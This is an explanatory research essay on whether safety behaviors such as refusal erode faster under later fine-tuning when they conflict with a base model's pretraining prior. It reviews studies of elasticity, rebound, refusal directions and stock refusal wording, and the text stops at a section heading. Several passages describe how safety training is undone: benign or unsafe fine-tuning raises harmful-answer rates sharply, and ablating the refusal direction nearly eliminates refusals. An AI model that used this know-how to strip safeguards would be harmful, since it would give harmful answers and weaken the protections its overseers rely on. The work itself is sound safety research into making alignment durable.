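# Do safety behaviors that go against pretraining erode fastest under later training?

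## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is trained in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions in the same style, because the text it learned from contains both. Its pretraining prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different responses before any assistant or safety training.

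Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A setting in the formula controls how far the model can move from where it started. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any of these methods can train a model to behave safely. The safe behavior researchers measure most is refusal, in which the model declines a harmful request, typically with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that".

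Training seldom ends there. Developers add further stages, and customers fine-tune the finished model on their own data. Refusal often weakens during this later training, even under benign fine-tuning, which uses ordinary data with no harmful content. In one experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama 3 assistant on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, raised its harmful rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response) to 75.4%.

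One explanation for why safety behaviors erode under later training is that they conflict with pretraining. If a base model learned from text in which people mostly answer questions and rarely decline to, then refusal is learned late and conflicts with a much larger body of training, and almost any further training could bring back the older pattern. If this explanation is right, the safety behaviors that most contradict the pretraining prior should erode first.

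### The claim

The claim is that further training weakens a safety-trained behavior more if the base model gave that behavior a lower probability. The comparison is between two behaviors that safety training has brought to equal strength in the same model, with the same further training for both.

This claim is much stronger than the familiar observation that safety training is fragile. Safety training is fragile if refusal falls a lot under later training, even if every other trained behavior falls by the same amount. Showing that safety falls further than other skills isn't enough to establish the claim either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also tracked two skills that its models had acquired through training, one on science questions and one on news articles, and both declined much less than safety did under the same 100 examples. Safety might have declined more because the base model disfavored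 it, but the cause could equally be that safety training changed very little inside the model, or that the later data happened to push against safety. Testing the claim requires measuring what the base model would have done and comparing behaviors that differ on that measure.

If two behaviors are equally strong at the end of safety training but began at different base rates, training must have moved them different distances. The claim therefore amounts to saying that the behavior that training moved further also falls back further. An experiment cannot test this while holding distance fixed, but it can hold fixed the number, variety and timing of the training examples, which all tend to vary with distance.

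### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, a base model shows behavior A on 1% of relevant prompts and behavior B on 60%. Safety training then raises both rates to 99%.

Percentages understate changes near 0% and 100%, so these rates are easier to compare as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 99% has about 4.6, and 1% has about −4.6. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it cuts failures by a factor of ten and raises the log-odds by about 2.3. In log-odds, safety training moved A by 9.2 units and B by only 4.2.

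Later training could then act in two quite different ways.

| | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 60% |
| After safety training | 99% | 99% |
| If later training undoes half of each shift | 50% | 92% |
| If later training subtracts 3 log-odds units from both | 83% | 83% |

In the third row, later training pulls each behavior halfway back to its level in the base model. A drops much more than B because it was much further from its base-model level. The claim predicts this pattern, and so does elasticity, the proposed tendency of a trained model to return to its pretraining distribution when trained further. In the last row, later training lowers both behaviors by the same amount, regardless of their levels in the base model. Safety is fragile in both rows, but only the third supports the claim.

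A study that measures only one behavior can't distinguish between the two. A fall in A from 99% to 50% would fit both a half-undone shift and a flat subtraction of 4.6 units. Many studies of refusal under fine-tuning report only one behavior, with one number before and one after.

### Measuring conflict with the prior

The most direct measure of conflict with pretraining is the base rate, which is how often the base model already shows the behavior when given the same prompts. This rate depends heavily on how the prompt presents the situation, because a base model continues whatever kind of document it seems to be in. It can respond very differently to a request laid out as a bare exchange between a user and an assistant than to one that opens by describing a polite, helpful AI assistant. Researchers sometimes treat the second case separately and use the term "alignment prior" for the mix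 of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model shows when told to act as a given character.

The other common measure is perplexity, which measures how unlikely one particular response is under the base model. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *P* over the response's tokens, where *P* is the probability the model gave each token, given the text before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Some papers report the average itself, called the loss, which ranks responses in the same order.

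Base rate and perplexity can give different results for how much a behavior conflicts with pretraining. A base model might decline most harmful requests, in varied wordings, yet assign a very low probability to one fixed apology as an answer to any of them. The conflict would then look small by base rate but large by perplexity. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, where they defend the view that responses the base model makes unlikely are easily overwritten. They count a refusal pattern as an outlier when its perplexity is high and its wording hardly changes from one request to the next, whether or not base models ever refuse. They also call perplexity a proxy, not a cause. Comparing two studies of "conflict with pretraining" therefore requires first checking which of these properties each one measured.

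### Measuring the loss

Loss can be measured in several ways, and papers often report only one. The end rate is how much of the behavior remains after later training. The points lost are the rate before later training minus the rate after. For refusal, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call this difference refusal erosion. They prefer it to the end rate, since a model can end with more refusal because it lost less or because it started with more. The share of the installed change that disappears is the points lost divided by the points that safety training had added to the base rate.

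These measures can rank the same behaviors in opposite orders. In the last row of the illustration, A and B both lose 16 points, but B looks far more fragile when the loss is measured as a share of what safety training had added. That share is 16% for A and 41% for B, because training had added only 39 points to B.

End rate and refusal erosion can also rank training methods differently in real data. Zhang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests paired with either fixed refusal strings or natural, request-specific safe responses, then fine-tuned both versions on 10,000 benign instructions. The version trained on natural responses ended with a lower harmful rate, 58.7% against 74.8%. But it had also started much lower, at 28.8% against 49.3%, so its harmful rate rose by 29.9 points, compared with 25.6 for the version trained on fixed refusals. The natural responses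 therefore did better by end rate but slightly worse by the size of this rise, which is the nearest equivalent to refusal erosion here.

The choice of measure reverses the ranking more sharply in a study of a different behavior. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four ways of training a model to ignore unsupported hints in a prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B". They then fine-tuned each trained model on benign instructions for 125 steps and measured how often it followed wrong hints. On Llama-3.1-8B, a reinforcement-learning method had cut this rate to 4.2%, and it rose back to 19.2%. An SFT method had cut it only to 35.0%, and it rose back to 49.2%. The increases are similar in percentage points, about 15 for reinforcement learning and 14 for SFT. As a share of the original improvement, the SFT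 method lost more, at 67% compared with 29%. In log-odds, the reinforcement-learning method lost more, at 1.76 units compared with 0.59.

If two behaviors start at the same true rate, the end rate, the points lost and the log-odds lost must all rank them identically, because each then depends only on where the behavior ends up. The disagreements above come from unequal starts. The share of the installed change can disagree with these measures even when the starts match perfectly. In log-odds, it is exactly half for both A and B in the row of the illustration that supports the claim. This share is useful for testing a different claim, that later training undoes a constant fraction of whatever safety training did. The points or log-odds lost from a matched start are the right measure for the claim as stated.

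Any measurement of erosion also needs a control model that gets the same later training without having had the safety training. Gupta and colleagues put the original Llama model, which had never had the hint-resistance training, through the same 125 steps, and its hint-following also rose, from 55.5% to 69.9%. After subtracting that rise, the loss for both methods was within noise of zero. Much of what looked like relapse was apparently a general effect of the fine-tuning. Studies of refusal rarely include this control.

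The other check is whether a model has lost only the behavior or also the internal representations behind it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with small transformers that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences missing some of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing the missing patterns, but the representations behind those patterns deteriorated only after much longer training. A drop in refusal may likewise leave most of the underlying representations intact. The claim concerns behavior, so the drop still counts as a loss, but it isn't evidence that later training erased those representations.

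### Does refusal contradict the prior at all?

The explanation assumes that base models comply with harmful requests and that safety training has to overturn this. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether base models do comply in *Base LLMs refuse too*. They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat models built on them. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

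Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the network's internal activations, which researchers obtain by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding this direction makes a model refuse more, and removing it makes a model refuse less. Kissane and colleagues took this direction from the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma and found that it also worked in the base models. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated them. They concluded that, in these two models, chat training strengthens a mechanism that pretraining had already built.

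But both models date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the web had begun to fill with ChatGPT's refusals. LLaMA 1 is the useful comparison because its web text is older than that. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Removing that direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Chat training seems to have added something new to this model.

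The researchers avoid treating this as a before-and-after comparison for ChatGPT, because LLaMA 1 was their only model from before ChatGPT and is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction. After publication, prompted by a comment from Lawrence Chan, they added that developers of newer models may filter pretraining text for safety or mix in synthetic and instruction data, so that a "base" model has already had something close to assistant training. A further test, in the discussion under the post, used Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data. Its refusal rate depended heavily on the prompt. It refused 13% of harmful requests given in a bare format and 100% when the prompt opened with Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were of the incompetent kind.

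Later measurements vary just as widely. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three newer base models. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found refusal rates of 21% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, 99% for a version with SFT only and 98% for the finished assistant. Some developers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of dialogues in which harmful requests are refused with an explanation.

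So refusal goes against pretraining in some models and hardly at all in others, which means the claim can be tested by comparing them. If later training undoes part of each model's shift from its base refusal rate, refusal should erode more slowly in a model whose base version already refused 97.5% of harmful requests than in one whose base version refused 29.5%. The comparison requires that both models start from the same trained refusal rate and get the same later training. If refusal erodes just as fast in both, that would be evidence against the claim, at least when the base rate is used to measure conflict with pretraining.

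Du and colleagues give a reason for caution even there. They tested the reverse transfer, applying the base model's refusal direction to the finished assistant. Removing the assistant's own direction cut its refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. The two directions had little in common geometrically, and the poor transfer also showed up in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, where Kissane and colleagues had seen chat training reinforce an existing mechanism. The results are compatible, since the assistant's direction can work in the base model even if the base model's direction doesn't work in the assistant. But they make the contrast between LLaMA 1 and its successors less clear. They also mean that a base model can refuse often through a mechanism that the assistant barely uses, in which case a high base rate might do little to keep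 the trained behavior from eroding.

### Confounds

A behavior's starting strength is the confound most likely to mislead, because measured rates hit a ceiling. With 100 test prompts, a behavior at 99% and one at 99.99% look the same, although the second is twice as strong in log-odds (9.2 against 4.6). Visible differences in starting rate also matter, because losing 2 log-odds units lowers the rate by 6 percentage points for a behavior that starts at 99% and by 35 for one that starts at 90%.

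*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) is so far the closest test of the claim's exact form, and it shows how to match starting strength. The researchers took the public base and SFT versions of OLMo-2-7B and trained the SFT version further on 52 million tokens of chemistry text. They then measured how much worse it had become at predicting 50,000 of the responses it had learned in SFT. Its predictions worsened more for responses that the base model had rated unlikely. Among responses that the SFT model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, loss rose about a quarter as much for those the base model already predicted well. The pattern also held within each source of SFT data, so differences between sources, such as code and conversation, don't explain it. Partial undoing would produce this pattern. But the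 responses came from a general mixture of chat, mathematics, code and other material, only some of which concerned safety, and a rise in loss on a given text doesn't show that a model will start answering harmful requests.

Behaviors that conflict more with pretraining tend to get more safety training, since a behavior that starts at 1% usually needs more examples to reach 99% than one that starts at 60%. The amount of safety training can greatly affect how much a behavior erodes. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares one Llama 3 model aligned on 256 examples with another aligned on 10,000. Both had a harmful rate of 0% before later training on 100 benign examples. Afterwards, the rate was 85.7% for the first and 59.6% for the second. The request type and base model are the same, so the gap can't come from the prior. The result also shows that a harmful rate of 0% is a poor measure of a safety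 behavior's starting strength. This confound would hide a real effect of the prior if the least natural behaviors get the most safety training, and create a false one if they get the least.

How recently a behavior was trained also affects how much it erodes. Lu and colleagues gave two copies of a one-billion-parameter model the same safety text and the same web text late in pretraining, but in opposite orders, followed by identical SFT and DPO. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, refusal fell by 2.6 points during DPO in the copy that saw the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the copy that saw it first. A comparison between a behavior from an early stage of training and one from a late stage would include this recency effect, regardless of how well either behavior fit with pretraining.

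Narrow training data can also confound the test. A fixed refusal string is improbable under the base model, and it is one short output attached to thousands of unrelated requests. Either property might make it easy to overwrite. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of training gradients don't separate the effects of length, grounding in the request and support in the model's prior. Narrow training can also leave a behavior weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues trained only on prompts that put the hint before the question. Two of the four methods removed more than 90% of hint-following in that position, but less than 10% when the hint came at the end of the prompt. If a later test used a different format from training, it would record a collapse even though the behavior had always been weak in that format.

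Finally, later training data rarely pushes equally hard on every behavior. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edits models so that they stop refusing, or so that they answer more briefly, and then tests whether each change survives further training. The SFT data includes refusals of harmful requests, which strongly oppose the first edit, but comparatively few examples that oppose brevity. If brevity lasted longer, the pretraining prior could be the reason, but the difference in the data would be a more obvious explanation. Benign fine-tuning of a safe model has the same problem. A dataset of harmless instructions in which the assistant always complies still trains compliance, and it opposes refusal far more strongly than it opposes, for instance, honesty about uncertainty.

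## The view that later training pulls a model back toward its pretraining

The most developed argument that later training partly undoes safety training starts from the difference in size between the pretraining and safety datasets. Pretraining can use trillions of tokens, while safety training may use only thousands of examples. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that when further training disturbs a network fitted to both datasets, the network keeps its fit to the larger one at the expense of the smaller one. If so, almost any additional training would move the model back toward what it learned in pretraining, even if the new data were harmless and unrelated to safety.

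They call this tendency elasticity and describe two forms of it. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution during alignment. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to that distribution when trained in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more deeply it was aligned. They also define inverse alignment, in which a model returns to within a small distance of its original state after training on far less data than its alignment used. Formally, they call a model elastic if some simple operation with a small dataset can cause this return.

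The formal definition of elasticity is weaker than the name suggests. It requires that a little further training can return the model to its earlier state, but not that this takes less training than moving it anywhere else. If a few hundred examples could easily move a model in any direction, it would count as elastic without being pulled toward pretraining. The case for such a pull therefore depends on the paper's theorem and experiments.

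### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Encoding a token takes about −log₂ *P* bits, where *P* is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Training minimizes the average number of bits per token, so Ji and colleagues treat training on several datasets as building a single code for all of them. In this framing, the better the model fits a dataset, the shorter the code for that dataset is.

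Their basic measure is the compression rate, the encoded length divided by the original length. Some datasets are more varied than others, so the researchers normalize this rate by subtracting log *M*, where *M* is the number of different responses the code has to cover. If a dataset has eight possible responses, a code that doesn't use their frequencies needs three bits for each. A code that averages two bits would score −1. A lower normalized compression rate means a better fit.

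The theorem considers a pretraining dataset, an alignment dataset and a small perturbation dataset that stands for later training. Let *k* be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and *l* the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the alignment data. If γ_p and γ_a are the normalized rates for pretraining and alignment, then

dγ_a/d*l* = Θ(−*k* · dγ_p/d*l*),

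where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The result holds when *k* is very large and *l* very small. As the perturbation grows, the fit to the alignment data worsens and the fit to the pretraining data improves, and the first change is about *k* times the second. With *k* = 1,000 and a constant of 1, a perturbation that lengthens the code for alignment data by 0.01 bits per token shortens the code for pretraining data by only 0.00001.

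This is the version on the project page from Peking University. In an earlier version, the rates for both datasets rose together. That version also defined the normalized rate with the opposite sign, so a rise meant a better fit, although the accompanying text described a rise as a worse fit. Both versions include the factor of *k*.

Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force acts on both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, so a spring 1,000 times as stiff stretches a thousandth as far. The analogy captures this ratio well but little else about the result. Two springs in series stretch together, whereas in the revised theorem one fit improves while the other worsens, so the researchers have to compare absolute values to keep the analogy. A stretched spring also snaps back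 when released, while a network's weights stay the same until an optimizer changes them.

### A law about volume

A simplified case helps explain where the factor of *k* comes from. Suppose a pretraining corpus has 1,000,000 documents, divided equally among three topics, and all documents on a topic are identical. Alignment adds 1,000 documents on the second topic, and later training adds ten on the third. A model fitted to the whole collection gives each topic a probability equal to its share of the documents.

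The ten new documents slightly enlarge the total, so the second topic's share falls and the loss on alignment documents rises by about 0.00001. The average loss on pretraining documents falls by about 0.00000001, a thousandth as much, because alignment had left the second topic over-represented and the new documents partly correct this. This correction is the only pull toward pretraining in the example, and it ends once later training has added 500 documents on the third topic. Adding more of them makes the fit to pretraining worse.

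The revised theorem likewise assumes that the alignment data and the later data are distributed like two of three equal slices of the pretraining corpus. It also assumes that, within each slice, the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed pattern in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues call the second assumption the main limitation of their theory. The first assumption matters more for the claim that unnatural behaviors erode fastest, because it makes the alignment data resemble text the model has already seen in abundance.

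The theorem doesn't represent conflict with pretraining. The simplified case can include such a conflict if the 1,000 alignment documents cover a fourth topic that was absent from pretraining. Their loss still rises by the same 0.00001 when the ten later documents are added, because the rise depends only on the total number of documents. A joint fit of this kind therefore gives no reason to expect unfamiliar behaviors to fade faster than familiar ones. Feng and colleagues found that they do in their chemistry experiment, which supports a pull toward pretraining.

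The theorem also assumes that the model is fit to all the data at once. In practice, a later stage usually trains only on its own data, so the loss no longer depends on how well the model fits earlier data. This greatly changes the size of the effect. In the simplified case, 100 later documents would raise the loss on alignment data by about 0.0001, but in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 benign examples made a safety-trained model answer most harmful requests. The joint fit might still predict the relative sizes of the effects, but it can't explain why so little training does so much damage.

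The order of training data matters in real models, but it makes no difference in a joint fit either. The two copies that Lu and colleagues trained on identical text in opposite orders lost very different amounts of refusal. Data volume can't easily explain the difference, since both copies had the same amount. They hypothesize that the final window of pretraining, the last data before instruction tuning, determines how a model adapts later.

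### Is it easier to train backward than forward?

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by comparing how easily a model can be trained back toward its starting point with how easily it can be trained further away. They ran one pass of SFT on a base model, with the data split into three equal parts, and saved the model after each part. Each saved model then generated responses to held-out prompts. The researchers trained earlier models on later models' responses (the forward direction) and later models on earlier models' responses (the backward direction). A lower training loss in the backward direction would indicate that going back is easier.

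They used three base models, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, and three datasets. Alpaca represented helpfulness. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, represented honesty. BeaverTails, a set of safe and unsafe answers to risky questions, represented harmlessness.

The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied widely. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, training the second saved model toward the first gave a loss of 0.1589, compared with 0.2018 in the other direction. For the same base model on TruthfulQA, training the third toward the second gave 0.1719, compared with 0.1721 in the other direction. The table shows each gap as a percentage of the forward loss, with nine comparisons for each dataset.

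| Dataset | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (helpfulness) | 1.3% | 10.8% | 29.8% |
| TruthfulQA (honesty) | 0.1% | 6.9% | 24.9% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.3% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The gaps are typically smallest for safety. They should be largest there if they measure how strongly pretraining opposes each kind of training and safety is the least natural of the three. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the datasets differ in many other ways, including the length and style of their answers. The published results also give a single loss for each comparison, with no spread across repeated runs, so a gap of 0.0002 is hard to tell from noise.

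A bigger problem is that the two directions use different training data. Unless a model memorizes another model's responses, their randomness limits how low its loss on them can go. If the first saved model wrote plainer or more repetitive responses than the third, its responses would produce a lower loss even in a network with no tendency to go back. Subtracting each saved model's loss on its own responses would remove most of this difference, and the result would come closer to measuring how far training has to move the model.

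Even with that correction, the experiment can only show that a model moves more easily to an earlier point in the same SFT run. All three saved models have already had SFT, and the first was trained on a third of the data. Extending the result to the base model requires assuming that moving back keeps getting easier all the way to the start of SFT.

### Training a behavior in and then out

The rebound experiment comes closer to testing erosion. Ji and colleagues first trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, and then on between 100 and 2,000 "negative" ones. In one task, the models continued the openings of IMDb film reviews. The positive examples were favorable reviews, and a classifier measured the share of continuations that were favorable. In the other task, the positive examples were safe answers from BeaverTails and the negative ones were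 unsafe answers, and a separate model scored the safety of each response.

Models with more positive training started with better scores, which fell faster over the first few negative examples, then more slowly until they leveled off. The researchers attribute the early fall to rebound, because the model was far from its pretraining distribution, and the leveling-off to resistance, because it had almost returned. A pull that weakens as the model nears that distribution would produce a curve like this. But the experiment tracked behavior scores, which can also level off because the model has learned what the negative examples teach. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the final score with the base model's.

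The models with the most positive training also ended up with the worst scores. A simple pull toward pretraining can't explain this. Suppose a base model scores 50, and two aligned versions score 90 and 80. If later training takes each halfway back, they end at 70 and 65. The first falls further but stays ahead, as it would at any strength of pull that was the same for both. For the model with more positive training to end up behind, that training must have changed something besides the model's distance from its starting point, such as its sensitivity to new examples.

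The design also makes it hard to separate a pull toward pretraining from the direct effect of the later data, which oppose the earlier data. Even a model with no such pull would produce fewer favorable reviews after training on unfavorable ones. Some of the data combinations also fall outside the theorem's range, which covers only perturbations much smaller than the alignment data. The most extreme combination has twice as many negative examples as positive ones.

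Ji and colleagues also reversed the order on the IMDb task, training Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on negative examples first. The rebound appeared again when positive training followed. This control rules out the explanations that negative text is easier to learn or that positive behavior is especially fragile. The other problem remains, because the second dataset still teaches the opposite of the first. The control also covers only film reviews. If the result held for refusal, a model trained to comply with harmful requests should recover its original refusals as readily as a safety-trained model loses its new ones.

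The rebound doesn't seem to depend on SFT. The researchers saw it again when they used DPO for the second stage of the IMDb task, with negative responses as the preferred ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later applied the idea to individual examples, attributing reversion mainly to those that produce large gradients.

### Larger models and longer pretraining

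Two trends in the rebound experiment seem to favor a pull from pretraining. Larger Qwen models lost their aligned behavior faster at first and more slowly afterward. Ji and colleagues found the same tendency in TinyLlama, a small open model, where checkpoints with more pretraining lost the behavior faster. They compared checkpoints taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and the trend also appeared at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens in an additional test on film reviews.

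Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which is a plausible alternative explanation for the trend with model size. A model that learns faster from 100 negative examples will drop faster, regardless of what pretraining contributed. The reverse-order experiment fits this explanation, because larger models also rebounded more strongly when the second stage was positive.

In the TinyLlama experiment, aligned behavior faded faster in models with more pretraining. This looks like a more direct test of the theorem, because pretraining volume is the quantity in it, and Ji and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the theorem. But the theorem concerns the ratio between two changes, and a ratio can grow because its denominator shrinks. In the simplified case, doubling the pretraining corpus doubles the ratio but halves the rise in alignment loss. In the proof of the earlier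 version, the change for the smaller dataset also shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/*k*. On this account, more pretraining should make the aligned behavior itself fade more slowly under the same later data, so the experiment's result needs some other explanation.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) points to a possible explanation that doesn't require a pull in any particular direction. It compares two fine-tuning runs that are identical except for a small disturbance, and measures the barrier between the resulting models, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line between their weights. By this measure, longer pretraining made small vision models more stable. It could make language models less stable, both in MultiBERT, a set of older text models with many saved checkpoints, and in OLMo models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The paper tentatively suggests that a language model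 may overfit its pretraining distribution and become brittle. A brittle model would lose aligned behavior quickly under almost any later training.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment. They also do not establish how much data it takes for elasticity to appear. Experiments that change the pretraining data and keep later training the same would test more directly whether models are pulled back toward their pretraining, though researchers dispute whether the models in one such line of work revert.

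### An independent test

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the two-stage design with newer models and a different theory. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, each first trained briefly on Alpaca to follow instructions. In the safety test, they trained the Llama and Gemma models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, using 8,192 examples in each stage. They left Qwen out of this test because its base version had already had some safety training.

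Safety quickly returned to roughly its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. A model that had gained more safety must therefore have lost it faster to return in about the same time, which broadly agrees with the rebound that Ji and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues also tested the reverse with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave much more widely. A few steps of training on benign answers removed most of the misbehavior. Trained misbehavior can therefore be as easy to reverse as trained safety, as a pull toward the starting point would predict. In both cases, though, the second dataset again taught the opposite of the first.

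They then tested whether later training had restored the models' original distribution. For each first-stage length, they selected the checkpoint at which behavior had returned to its baseline, to within half a percentage point for safety, and measured how well that checkpoint predicted the first-stage training data. If later training had restored the original distribution, the checkpoint should have predicted that data no better than the base model did.

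In every run, models whose safety had returned to baseline still predicted the safe answers better than the base model did. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the perplexity of the safe answers was about 4.0 for the base model. At the checkpoints where safety had returned to baseline, it was about 3.2 after a first stage of 128 steps and 2.8 after one of 1,024. Some of this improvement may come from the second stage, which used the same kind of prompts, but that less obviously explains why the improvement grew with the length of the first stage. Models with longer first stages also relearned the original behavior faster when retrained on it. Huang and colleagues consider these results compatible with elasticity, but they point out that a pull toward pretraining cannot by itself explain what remains. Perplexity is also closely related to the compression rate on which Ji and colleagues built their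 theory.

Their own theory does without a stored memory of pretraining. When SFT raises the probability of a training response, it lowers the model's other responses, and the ones that are currently most likely fall the most. Let *S* be the probability of an aligned response. Let *C*₊ measure how concentrated the model's aligned responses are, and *C*₋ do the same for its misaligned ones. *C* is 1 if a single response takes all the probability, and 0.1 if ten responses share it equally. In the simplest case, where learning one response has no side effects on similar ones, the rebound force is

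−*S* · *C*₊ + (1 − *S*) · *C*₋.

A negative value lowers the alignment score. Suppose that a model is aligned 90% of the time, and that its misaligned responses are spread evenly over ten options. If its aligned responses are also spread evenly over ten options, the force is −0.08. If it always uses the same refusal, the force is −0.89, about eleven times as strong. The pretraining distribution doesn't appear in the formula, and affects the force only by influencing what the model does now. Without any push from the new data, the alignment score stops changing at 50% in the first case and about 9% in the second, whatever the base model's score was.

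Longer training on similar examples may concentrate a model's responses, and a concentrated distribution rebounds more strongly. This could explain why the curves crossed in the film-review and safety experiments. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of concentration with four sets of safe responses to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set repeated a single refusal. The second used ten stock refusals, the third used ordinary safe answers from another model, and the fourth used those answers rewritten in ten styles. The models started with equal safety rates, but those trained on narrower sets lost safety faster, whether the second stage used unsafe answers or Alpaca.

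The Alpaca condition is useful because, unlike the second stages in most of these experiments, it doesn't directly teach unsafe answers. But the same dataset was also used for the warm-up, so any return toward baseline could be a return to the warm-up rather than to pretraining. That return would be faster because models tend to relearn familiar data quickly. The researchers describe their experiments only as consistent with the theory, since they can't measure its forces directly in a large model. The four response sets probably also differ in the probability a base model assigns them, and matching the safety rates doesn't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of narrowness.

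## The view that responses the base model finds unlikely are easily overwritten

Training a model to answer every harmful request with a stock refusal makes its responses narrow and teaches it wording that the original model would rarely have produced. Zhang and colleagues call such a pattern an outlier mode, and argue that these two properties together make refusals easy to lose. A model learns the pattern quickly because it only has to attach one string to a broad category of requests. But the pattern has little connection to the model's other behavior, so later training on ordinary text overwrites it.

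Elasticity attributes erosion to the imbalance between pretraining and all later training, while the outlier account attributes it to the wording of the safety examples, which a developer can change. If the outlier account is right, two models that decline the same requests could lose that behavior at very different speeds, depending on how they word their refusals.

Fully trained assistants use a narrow range of wording in their refusals. Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to the assistant versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of responses to harmless instructions but more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama's responses to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

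### What the diagnostics measure

To study how a model learns a stock refusal, the researchers first trained Llama-3-8B on harmful requests paired with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural safe response written for each request. Within about 100 training steps, the model's output matched either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even on requests outside the training data. Its match with the natural responses stayed far lower.

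Much of this contrast comes from measuring exact matches. A model that has learned to output one sentence will match it on any new request. A request has many good natural responses, so a model could write a good one without reproducing the one in the test set. The result shows that a model can learn a stock refusal the way it learns any other constant output. It doesn't show that improbability matters, since a constant sentence that the base model found likely would also be easy to match.

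The second diagnostic compares gradients, which give the direction and size of the change a training example would make to the weights. Zhang and colleagues computed them for four harmful requests, without training the model, and only for the final layer, which turns internal activations into token probabilities. The last column gives the similarity in direction to the fixed refusal's gradient, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

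| Target response | Loss | Gradient norm | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

In this layer, the gradient norm for a fixed refusal is about the same as for an arbitrary sentence and eight times as large as for a natural response. But the norms add less to the evidence from the losses than they seem to. In the final layer, a token's contribution to the gradient grows with the gap between the model's prediction and the correct token. A token with a probability of 0.001 contributes almost as much as a token can, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes roughly a tenth of that. Improbable responses therefore have large gradients almost by definition. Natural responses also differ from one request to the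 next, so their contributions partly cancel when averaged, while those of a repeated string add up.

These gradients also come from before the model has learned any of the responses. Supporting the account requires evidence of how much harmless training disturbs each kind of response once the model has learned it.

### Writing refusals the model might have written

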